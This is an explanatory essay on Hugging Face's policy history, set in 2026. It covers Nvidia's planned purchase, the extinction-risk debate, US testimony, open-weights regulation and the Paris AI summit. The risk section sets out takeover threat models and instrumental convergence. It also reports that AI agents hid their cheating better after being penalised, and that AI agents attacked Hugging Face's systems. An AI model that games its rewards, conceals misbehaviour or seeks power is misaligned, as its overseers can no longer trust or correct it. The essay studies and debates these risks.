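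The purchase was still pending on 17 November, when Nvidia's quarterly results listed it among the company's announced agreements, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia expects to complete it in the first half of 2027 and can easily afford it, since the price equals about ten days of sales in the reported quarter. It is less certain whether Nvidia's next chief executive will share Huang's enthusiasm for open models, and Hugging Face's users now have to rely on promises from a man who no longer runs the company.

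Open weights give those users some protection, because they can copy their models to another site if Nvidia becomes a bad owner. Moving the 18 million people who look for models on Hugging Face would be much harder. Nvidia would also control the rules on gating and banned content. It would employ the ethics researchers who stay, so Mitchell and her colleagues would be studying the harms of an industry that buys most of its chips from their employer.

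## The case for treating extinction as a serious risk

Delangue puts the chance of an AI catastrophe close to zero. Many people who build or study the most capable systems put it at 10 per cent or more, and some expect the danger within a few years. They argue that several developments are each fairly likely and would together leave people unable to correct a mistake, though few claim to know exactly how a catastrophe would happen.

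### The argument step by step

The argument begins with the possibility that AI will outperform people at most tasks. Paul Christiano, an American researcher who helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, cites a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems completed fewer than 2 per cent of them acceptably a year ago and now complete about 40 per cent, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). He also expects *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI and each advance speeds up the next. In mathematics, he says, AI made more progress in October 2026 than people had in the previous decade. He concedes that machine learning is "messier" and more limited by computing power, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member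 says* (2026), so mathematics may be an unusually favourable case.

Developers also cannot reliably give these systems the goals they intend. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained why to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Programmers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code, but a language model's behaviour depends on its weights, and nobody can read its goals from them. Training rewards whatever scores well, which may not be what the developer wanted. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* gives Christiano's example of AI agents that hid their cheating better after developers penalised them for it. Christiano expects his own method, which relies on people's judgements of a model's answers, to "probably break down at some point", according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous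 moment”*.

A wrong goal becomes dangerous because many goals require the same intermediate steps, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom named *instrumental convergence*. A system meant to maximise profit and one meant to prove theorems can both achieve more with extra computing power, and neither can finish if somebody switches it off. The argument requires only a system that plans well towards a goal, not one that feels malice or fears death, so it answers Delangue's complaint that people fear AI because they imagine human motives in software. It applies less to a system that does one limited task and stops, and nobody has shown that trained models generally pursue goals single-mindedly.

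A company that saw these dangers would normally slow down, but competition discourages it, because every laboratory can believe at the same time that somebody less careful would otherwise get there first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that people there understood the risk and carried on for this reason.

The last step is that engineers usually learn from accidents but would have no chance to learn from this one. In the first of his Toronto lectures, which Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano defined an *AI takeover* as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he counts a takeover as a disaster even if everyone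 survives. The five steps therefore lead most directly to a permanent loss of control. To conclude that humans would go extinct, one must also assume that the systems would have some reason to kill people or would not keep the planet habitable.

### The most disputed steps

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided a similar argument into six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated how likely each was to happen by 2070, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

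| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build powerful AI that plans towards goals | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Systems with safe goals are much harder to build than tempting systems without them | 40% |
| Some of the unsafe systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| The outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

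Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 per cent, although Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The two steps at 40 per cent matter most to the dispute. Putting both at 10 per cent would give a total of 0.3 per cent, while putting both at 90 per cent would give 26 per cent. Two well-informed people can therefore differ almost a hundredfold by disagreeing about how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from a failure.

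Koçak, Puranam and Truong found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree* (2026), which used language models to analyse arguments from a long-running interview podcast. Guests who disagreed about existential risk mostly differed over forecasts and over cause and effect. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage, and personal AI assistants to block manipulation much as spam filters block junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require software that never has a bug. Yampolskiy's standard is too strict, since a danger can be small even if nobody can guarantee that it is zero, but LeCun's optimism depends on the defenders surviving the first serious attack. The comparison did not include Mitchell,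 and values may matter more in her dispute with people who fear extinction, as Bristow and colleagues suggested.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, argues that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, because AI depends on them to mine metals, make chips, lay cables and run power plants. It could do without them only after machines had taken over all of that work, and people would have an opportunity to intervene at each stage of automation. This is a good reason to doubt that extinction could come soon, but it is a weaker objection to the takeover Christiano describes, because a system that needs workers could control them without killing them.

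### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio, Luccioni's former supervisor, had known the arguments about dangerous AI for years without giving them much attention. He changed his mind in the months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might arrive within a few years or decades. He also worried that digital systems can share what they learn far faster than people can. In an essay on his website in August 2023, he admitted that researchers find it hard to accept that their life's work could do great harm, and said that thinking about his children and grandson had made him face the question.

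Bengio had little to gain from changing his mind about AI risk, though his change of mind is not evidence about AI itself. He had spent his career on the research he now wanted to restrain, and he did not run a company that could profit from fear of AI.

Some critics say that discussing extinction distracts from the harms AI already causes. Yoshua Bengio replied in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) that society should deal with present and future harms together. He had worked on the Montréal Declaration, a set of ethical principles for AI, in 2017 and 2018. Governments already combine the two on climate change, Luccioni's subject, when they build defences against future sea-level rise while helping farmers through a drought. Bengio's reply is weaker when present and future harms need different measures and a parliament has time for only one.

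*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* accepts some research into extinction but denies that the risk deserves to be a global priority, because regulators and academics have limited attention. It compares the case for prioritizing extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell, however unlikely, would be infinitely bad. Three of its four authors work at Mila, Bengio's institute. Bengio replied in a 2024 essay that the wager depends on a tiny probability, whereas AI researchers in surveys give extinction a probability far too large to ignore.

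In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit trying to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own. If LawZero succeeded, its system would have no goal to advance by gathering resources or resisting being switched off. Companies would still have a commercial reason to build AI agents.

### The warnings of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake. He called Anthropic's decision to stay in the race a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not take on everyone's behalf. He wanted American laboratories to agree on a slower pace, and said preventing a global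 race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable. His complaint about who decides resembles the one Mitchell and her co-authors made in 2023.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him and put the odds of extinction at more than 10 per cent. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). According to Western Standard's *Anthropic AI researcher warns 'AI could kill all humans' within 'next decade'*, he considered the risk from Anthropic's current models minimal but was worried about a superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. His statement about the plan is better evidence than his estimate, because he is in a position to know whether Anthropic has a plan but has no special way of measuring the odds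 of extinction.

Dario Amodei followed within days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) did not rest his case on extinction alone, but listed loss of control alongside cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. He argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that misaligned agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage within six to twelve months, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted "an extra year or two" for alignment work rather than a halt, and he did not want China to overtake the United States. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down and that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to preserve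 American dominance.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers and governments can make the risk of disaster much smaller through their choices, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds. The blogger thezvi objected, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, and that Anthropic encourages the race by taking part in it.

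Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November. He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September but spoke only for himself. He saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" and told the audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most of them. Hinton, who introduced him, called the message terrifying and planned to repeat it to a group of government leaders, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026).

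Paul Christiano called for a pause in improving the algorithms behind the leading models until security and alignment are ready, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). He worries that if a laboratory built a dangerous system, somebody might steal it even if the laboratory did not release it.

Christiano also complained that companies hold the most important evidence. According to Infobae, he said three researchers from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, spent weeks examining private data at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about the speed of progress, but could not publish the results. People outside the company must therefore take this part of his case on trust, a situation Mitchell's documentation was meant to prevent.

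### Personal estimates and expert surveys

The best-known estimates describe different events over different periods.

| Person and date | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 1 year | 4% |
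| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 3 years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover, if developers build as fast as they can | Not stated | About 50% |

Christiano's last figure applies only if nobody slows down, so it does not mean that his estimate rose from 15 to 50 per cent in two months. He hopes the real probability is much lower.

All of these numbers are personal judgements. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from the records of many houses, but AI has never caused an extinction. Christiano told his audience that he had no quantitative model or set of comparable cases, and that any figure expresses "someone's subjective opinion". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when the head of a research team says 10 per cent, the public hears an expert measurement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate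 breaks containment* explains that inside a laboratory the same number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. This is a good reason not to treat 10 per cent as a finding. Gary Marcus, a scientist and longstanding critic of the industry, sees no credible near-term route to extinction, according to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, although he thinks AI could worsen cyberattacks and the danger from biological weapons.

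Surveys depend less on any one person's opinion. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. A separate group was asked only about such outcomes caused by people's inability to control AI, and gave a median of 10 per cent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the wording or the choice of respondents doubled the answer. Only about 15 per cent of those invited took part.

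The Forecasting Research Institute found lower numbers in a 2022 tournament. Its AI experts gave a median estimate of a 3 per cent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while its *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions on other subjects, gave 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters also expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, but it did so in July 2025. Underestimating AI's abilities weakens their extinction estimate but doesn't prove it wrong.

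Both surveys predate the events of 2026 and gave lower figures than most of the individual warnings. People who think the danger is high are more likely to take jobs in alignment research and to speak up, so the most outspoken people are not a representative sample. The surveys still show that concern about extinction extends well beyond a few executives with a commercial interest.

### Rejecting the choice

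In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan accept that AI might one day wipe out humanity, but they think the people who control it are the greater danger, because a person with AI's help could probably do anything a rogue system might do, and do it sooner. They note that the executives who signed the May 2023 statement were well placed to use AI to gain wealth and power. They want institutions that can reduce existing harms and respond to new ones, and ask whether a democratic majority anywhere wants superintelligence.

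They put present harms first because they believed runaway AI would need a scientific breakthrough nobody could foresee. They wrote that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the executives should shut down their data centres at once. Christiano now expects serious danger within three years, and Coxon has suggested a temporary ban. Anyone who accepts their forecasts can no longer give extinction a lower priority on the grounds that it is distant. The worry about who controls AI does not depend on those forecasts, since a government can use existing systems for mass surveillance.

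Common Dreams quotes two academics who share that worry but disagree about superintelligence. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, says it is not coming and blames "technofascists" instead of software. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, wants companies to stop training new frontier models and elected governments to take over decisions from the industry.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption gradually weaken societies until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. If she is right, work on present harms also reduces existential risk. But it would not be enough to prevent the sudden takeover that Christiano describes, because a society with fair hiring software could still lose control of a superintelligent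 system.

Some policies serve both aims. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a moratorium on data centres, a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. A data-centre moratorium would limit both pollution and the computing power available for larger models. Richards and colleagues support keeping autonomous AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, which would be sensible whether the system was superintelligent or merely faulty. But they warn that limits on publishing models and datasets might help prevent a rogue AI while making it harder to inspect existing systems and prevent monopolies.

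## Testimony and comments to United States policymakers

American officials will help decide whether developers may publish powerful models. Hugging Face lists 22 statements and filings it made to Congress and federal agencies between June 2022 and March 2026. Most were responses to questions from the government, so their subjects reflect official priorities as well as the company's.

The list includes Mitchell's November 2023 statement to senators, under her company title. It leaves out her July 2023 remarks to House Democrats and her September 2024 Senate testimony, where she said she was appearing as a researcher. Those two texts are better read as her own views than as company policy.

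### Accountability and openness in June 2023

In 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked for comments on how to hold AI developers accountable. Hugging Face replied on 12 June. It recommended norms for documentation and transparency and wanted officials to draw on the expertise of everyone with a stake in AI, according to its summary of the reply, *AI Policy @🤗*. NTIA received about 1,447 comments (NTIA, 2023), so a later rule's resemblance to this advice would be weak evidence that Hugging Face had inspired it.

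Ten days later Delangue testified at a House science committee hearing on how AI innovation could serve the national interest. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he asked for more money for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and supported a national programme to give researchers computing power and data. He wanted developers to document their datasets as well as their models. He also wanted many people to find useful applications for AI, rather than a few organisations to build ever more capable models. People who fear that AI could cause extinction would welcome less investment in the most capable models, but Delangue did not ask for any limit on building them.

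He argued that openness also makes AI safer, and gave the example of a watermark for machine-written text. Researchers at the University of Maryland developed it using OPT, Meta's open model. Their method makes a language model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that software can later detect. They could test it because they could run OPT themselves, but anyone else with a copy of OPT can generate text without the watermark.

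Delangue testified just over three weeks after the statement on extinction. He acknowledged that open systems can attract malicious actors and listed gating, moderation and restrictive licences among the remedies. He did not mention extinction or loss of control. His remedies would do little to stop a determined attacker with a copy of a dangerous model.

VentureBeat reports that he told the committee open science and open-source AI were "extremely aligned with the American values and interests". The company therefore appealed to national advantage from the start, though in 2023 it also made detailed proposals on documentation and bias.

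### Mitchell's advice to Congress in 2023

On 26 July 2023 House Democrats held a discussion of AI's risks and asked how to anticipate current and future harms. Mitchell told them that the solutions were "rather dry and boring", and that this was partly why so few people worked on them. She considered foresight the most important skill, and said some companies were wrong to claim that nobody can predict these harms well.

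She was particularly worried about people believing what AI systems tell them. A false medical answer can endanger someone's life, and a system that adapts its messages to each person could push people towards extremism or defraud the elderly on a huge scale. She also described biases too subtle for most people to notice, such as the tendency of image generators to put white men in the centre of the picture. She did not mention extinction, although the Democrats had asked about future harms.

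Mitchell thought that people who had suffered discrimination were often best at recognising where it might happen again. This is a good reason to include them when a company designs a hiring program. The argument is weaker for loss of control of AI, which nobody has experienced.

That autumn a bipartisan group of senators held a series of forums on AI. Delangue gave a statement at the first, in September, and Mitchell contributed one to the session on high-impact AI on 1 November. Her statement described how regulation might apply to five groups: people whose work or lives supply the data, developers, organisations that deploy AI, its users, and everyone it affects. The last group includes people who never chose to deal with AI, such as those under surveillance.

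The senators discussed "doomsday scenarios" at a separate session on 6 December. The research institute Data & Society (2023) reports that its director, Janet Haven, told them the best way to address theoretical future risks was to address the harms AI was already doing to Americans. Her advice would work only if measures against the present harms also reduced the future risks.

The Senate AI Working Group says more than 150 experts took part in the forums. It credits the forums collectively in the policy roadmap it published afterwards, which does not show that Mitchell or Delangue influenced the roadmap.

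### The 2024 comment on open weights

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required NTIA to consult the public and report to him on *dual-use foundation models* with widely available weights. The order used this term for large, general models that could seriously threaten security, for example by helping non-experts create biological weapons or by evading human control through deception.

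Hugging Face (2024) replied in a 20-page comment that the risks of open models were mostly similar to those of other software. It ranked sexual images made without consent as the most serious and pressing risk of new models, partly because openness affected that risk. The comment was more candid than Delangue's testimony, which had treated misuse in general terms. The company also said it had acted against models trained to copy a person's voice or likeness without consent. Its enforcement was evidently incomplete, since 404 Media found thousands of models of real people on the site the following year.

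The company doubted that open weights would help hostile governments, which could build their own models. For other attackers, it set out when open weights would be more dangerous than a model that people can use only through a company's service:

- The attacker needs to retrain the model in ways the service does not allow.
- Software can easily recognise the harmful output.
- The service's safeguards can withstand simple attempts to get around them.

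Hugging Face reasons that keeping weights private achieves little if anyone can bypass a closed model's safeguards and get the same help. This is a sensible test, but the case for open weights then depends on closed models having poor safeguards. As laboratories improve those safeguards, open weights become relatively more dangerous by the company's own standard.

Hugging Face also argued that secrecy would not keep powerful models out of circulation for long. It said that a comparable open model had followed every prominent closed one, and that the software company Databricks had reportedly trained a competitive model for $10 million. Withers (2024) noted in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, that rising costs and secrecy might lengthen the delay before open models catch up. A delay can still be valuable if it gives people time to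 prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find.

NTIA had asked whether the computation used in training was a good measure of risk. The executive order set its threshold at 10²⁶ calculations. Hugging Face answered that no single number measures what a model can do, that developers would adapt to any fixed limit, and that the most worrying models fell far below the threshold. The company proposed a voluntary system in which developers would report the tests they had run, along with transparency requirements for all commercial products.

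The first two objections are strong, particularly as training becomes more efficient. The third is weaker because it assumes that one threshold should cover every kind of harm. A small image generator can terribly harm the woman in a fake picture, but it cannot take control of a country. Congress could regulate such generators separately and still use a computation threshold to decide which large models need closer inspection.

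The comment says little about catastrophe. It suggests checking whether training data covers subjects such as nuclear devices, and keeping existing controls on dangerous information. It does not discuss AI evading human control, even though the order had named that danger. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company thought this danger unimportant, although it never argued that.

In July 2024 NTIA advised the government to monitor open-weight models instead of restricting them. Hugging Face wanted this outcome, but its comment may not have caused it, since Meta and other companies with open models had the same interest. A weakness of monitoring is that officials may discover a dangerous ability only after people have downloaded the model.

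### Mitchell on existential risk

In September 2024 Mitchell testified to a Senate judiciary subcommittee about the AI industry. Hendrix (2024), in *Transcript*, lists her as a former Google scientist and omits her Hugging Face title. William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI, also testified.

Mitchell (2024), in *Oversight of AI*, acknowledged that people disagree about whether existential risk or current harm should come first, but wrote that "the solutions are largely the same". She wanted researchers to study how training data affects a model's behaviour by changing one part of the data, retraining the model under controlled conditions, and comparing the results. They would repeat the experiment with gradually larger models to predict how the next one would behave.

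She had seen the need for this in 2015, when she gave an image-description system photographs of a huge oil depot explosion that had injured dozens of people. The system commented on how great the scene was. She blamed training data full of cheerful captions. She thought even an existential harm, such as a model activating weapons while denying it, would be most likely if the training data contained something similar.

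This is Mitchell's most useful contribution to the dispute, because it gives both sides an experiment to run, but it puts too much weight on the training data. Developers now also train models by rewarding successful results, and a model can discover a tactic that earns the reward without having seen an example, as with Christiano's agents that hid their cheating. A researcher who examined only the training text could easily miss such a tactic. Mitchell acknowledged that experts disagree about whether models can do things unlike anything in their data.

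Her policy proposals would help with both kinds of danger. She wanted companies to document foreseeable harms before building a system, and to disclose sensitive information confidentially to independent bodies if they could not publish it. She wrote that companies should use due diligence to help decide whether to develop a technology at all. Nearly two years before OpenAI's agents attacked her employer, she also suggested paying special attention to AI that can act in the real world.

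Mitchell also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers. Employers can usually dismiss American workers without giving a reason, so she considered the existing protections virtually meaningless. An official reporting channel would help both an engineer who discovers a biased product and one who fears a loss of control of AI. METR's researchers could also use it to report the findings from Anthropic that they could not publish.

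What should happen after a warning remains in dispute. Christiano wants developers to pause. In testimony, Mitchell proposed ways to find out about a danger but did not say who could stop a company from continuing or how much risk would justify stopping it.

### National advantage and the July 2026 letter

Hugging Face filed its recommendations for the Trump White House's AI Action Plan in March 2025. The plan came out that summer and supported open models as a strategic asset, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea* (2026). This was a favorable outcome for the company, but it does not show that officials followed its advice.

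Hugging Face's list for 2024 includes filings on misuse and on reporting requirements for advanced models. Most filings from 2025 and early 2026 concern scientific research, technical standards or the workforce. One exception, from February 2026, was about the security of AI agents, five months before agents broke into the company's systems. The shift in topics mainly reflects what the new administration was asking about, since the titles come from government requests.

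By July 2026, policymakers in Washington were less friendly to open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and the White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused the company of copying an American model. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) reports that the administration was considering sanctions on Chinese developers. Lawmakers alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face had also proposed a compulsory "kill switch" for AI models, though it is hard to see how anyone could enforce this on downloaded models.

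On 24 July Hugging Face and 24 other companies and groups signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter against "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories asked for public investment in shared datasets and tests, and for more computing power for start-ups and researchers. They also defended *distillation* (training one model on another's output) and wanted targeted laws against theft instead of broad limits on the technique.

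The letter is mostly about competition and American leadership, and does not mention bias, surveillance, consent or pollution. Hugging Face told NTIA in 2024 that officials should judge openness by a model's datasets and development as well as its weights, but the letter includes no request that developers disclose anything about either. Hugging Face was willing to leave these concerns out, though it may still hold them, since a letter that 25 organisations can sign will naturally omit some of what each believes.

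The signatories conceded that nobody can control weights after their release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar ability. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to respond to the July attack because closed ones restricted cybersecurity work, according to AsiaOne. Closed laboratories could solve part of that problem by loosening restrictions for trusted defenders, without releasing weights that attackers could also use.

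They also wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". Mitchell and Luccioni have asked for attention to such harms because they want them regulated more. The letter uses the same idea to argue against restrictions meant to prevent harms that have not yet happened. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable for faults that developers can correct later, but not for an AI takeover.

One difficulty with the appeal to national advantage is that Chinese companies can also use American open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) argued in Fortune that the letter's supporters were closer to Beijing's position on openness than to that of OpenAI and Anthropic, which had warned Washington about strong Chinese open models. The signatories can answer that America gains if the rest of the world builds on American models. Shepard (2026) pointed out that Nvidia could also gain, through higher chip sales.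 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face less than six weeks after the letter appeared.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the original signatories. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these companies would gain most from a crackdown on open weights. But Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an August copy of the letter, lists more than 250 signatories, including Google and OpenAI but not Anthropic. The letter opposes only "premature" restrictions and never mentions China, so OpenAI could sign it without withdrawing its warnings about Chinese models. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence of which restrictions it would accept.

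## The 2025 Paris summit and European AI law

France hosted the third international summit on AI in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Hugging Face presented its energy ratings there and backed new initiatives on sustainability, public-interest AI and child safety. Since July 2023, it had also been asking for lighter duties on open models in the European Union's AI Act. European officials agreed with much of this, often for their own reasons.

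### From Bletchley Park to Paris

The British government held the first summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, five months after the statement on extinction. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning of possible "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. Kahn (2025), in *LinkedIn cofounder Reid Hoffman, Hugging Face CEO Clement Delangue sign open letter*, reports that this summit and the second, in Seoul, dealt mainly with existential risk and other disasters, such as terrorists using AI to design a biological weapon. The French government wanted the Paris summit to cover job losses, discrimination and the benefits of AI as well.

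The Paris declaration has different priorities. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada begins with the public interest and the gap between countries that have digital technology and those that lack it. According to The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The AI Action Summit*, the governments also promised to avoid market concentration and make AI sustainable. They listed safety among the qualities AI should have and commended the work of the earlier summits, but did not mention extinction.

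The Innovator counts 58 countries among the signatories of the summit's declaration, while New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) gives 60. OpenUK, a British open-source group, notes that China signed but the United States and Britain did not. Britain complained that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did too little on national security. JD Vance, the American vice-president, told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Hugging Face had no formal part in the declaration because only governments and international bodies could sign it.

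Open-source developers saw Paris as a victory. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, recalls in *Paris AI Action Summit* that officials at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, and welcomes the growing view that safety depends on openness. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), the Stanford political scientist Rob Reich attributes the new agenda to France's wish to show that Europe can do more than regulate American companies, the open-source movement's success in changing the debate, and DeepSeek's release of a powerful open model three weeks before the summit. Hugging Face is a prominent part of the open-source movement and may deserve some of the credit, but Reich does not single it out.

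### Hugging Face's part in the summit

Hugging Face's best-documented contribution was an energy rating scheme for AI models. The company had submitted it to a call for projects, and the summit's organisers and the Paris Peace Forum selected it. The forum's *AI Energy Star Ratings* (2025) reproduces the company's description, which names Cohere, Meta, Salesforce and Carnegie Mellon University as collaborators.

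In December 2024 the company also launched the Frugal AI Challenge with the French ministry for ecological transition and Data for Good, a volunteer network. According to the Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Frugal AI challenge*, contestants had to detect climate misinformation in text, forest fires in photographs or illegal logging in sound recordings, using as little energy as possible. More than 60 teams took part, and the organisers announced the winners at the summit.

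France, the UN Environment Programme and the UN's telecommunications agency launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports 91 partners and lists Hugging Face, Mistral and Nvidia among the founding members. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which run some of the world's largest data centres, are not on the list. According to the coalition's founding document, members endorse common methods for measuring AI's environmental impact and want companies to report it, but none of this is binding.

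Luccioni's influence is easier to trace than her employer's. The Coalition for Sustainable AI's *Key Challenges in Fostering the Environmental Performance of AI* (2025), a position paper for the summit, cites an article she wrote with Gaël Varoquaux and Meredith Whittaker for evidence on the growth of models. It also recommends small, specialised models, as she had in "Power Hungry Processing". It lists her under two universities, not Hugging Face. But she was one of dozens of contributors, and Inria, the French computing research institute, coordinated the work with the ministry.

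France had also published a voluntary standard for frugal AI in June 2024, drawn up with more than 100 companies, associations and researchers. It has a commercial interest in having AI emissions compared, because its low-carbon grid gives developers that must disclose emissions a reason to build there. President Macron promoted this advantage with the slogan "plug, baby, plug", and OpenUK reports that he announced €109 billion of AI investment.

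Hugging Face had a smaller role in Current AI, a foundation that funds public datasets, open-source tools and audits. The foundation started with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names the French government, Google, Salesforce and several charities as core partners. Hugging Face was only a "supporter", which Fortune (2025) took to mean it had committed less money.

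Delangue was one of Current AI's "champions" and signed the open letter behind it, along with Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Reid Hoffman of LinkedIn. The signatories asked for public datasets in fields such as medicine, and for incentives to build smaller, open models that use less energy. Macron said the foundation would help develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe". He wanted European companies to compete, and Hugging Face, an open platform owned by American investors, was useful for that whatever its leaders thought about extinction risk.

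ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a nonprofit that builds free software to detect, review and report child sexual abuse material. ROOST's *Leading Technology Companies and Foundations Back New Initiative* (2025) says the nonprofit had raised more than $27 million for its first four years. Its founding partners included OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox. Hugging Face joined as an ordinary partner rather than a founding one.

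Jernite gives the company's reasons in *ROOST*. He argues that large developers keep their safety tools private as a competitive advantage, while small developers cannot afford to build their own. Free tools would help small developers and also Hugging Face, which has to moderate a very large site.

### Who felt sidelined

Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity" because governments had not responded urgently enough to the speed of AI progress. Reich thought it had reduced safety to an afterthought just as the heads of the leading laboratories were predicting transformative AI. He also argued that DeepSeek's success disproves the claim that safety warnings merely protect established companies. That does not follow, because those companies could have used the warnings to seek protection and still failed to keep DeepSeek out.

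The organisers said they were widening the discussion, and Kahn reports that France wanted to cover existential risks alongside the others. Bengio had led an international scientific report on AI safety, commissioned at Bletchley, and he presented it in Paris. According to a summit report published by the ITU, the telecommunications agency behind the sustainability coalition, his findings were out of step with a meeting that preferred "tools not rules". A former Chinese ambassador to Britain joked that Bengio's report was too long to read. Catastrophic risk was on the programme but had little effect on what governments promised.

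People worried about present harms were disappointed too. *AI Action Summit in Paris*, by AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin group that campaigns on the social effects of algorithms, asks whether the summit was a missed opportunity. It criticizes Macron for wanting to relax regulation and says the sustainability coalition would "merely feign resolve" without committing to anything. Extinction was no longer at the top of the agenda, but the summit did not produce strict rules on pollution or discrimination. Much of the attention went to investment and national competition.

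The Coalition for Sustainable AI has continued to work on common measurement standards. In a 2026 presentation, it listed 25 initiatives to make AI greener and 41 to use AI for environmental purposes. The latter may be valuable, but they do not reduce the emissions Luccioni measured.

### The 2023 paper on open source

The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on the riskiest uses of AI. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed adding duties for *foundation models*, large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It also proposed exempting most open-source components from the Act, but not open foundation models. According to Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023), the proposals prompted a joint response the following month from Open Future, Hugging Face, GitHub, Creative Commons, EleutherAI and the dataset group LAION.

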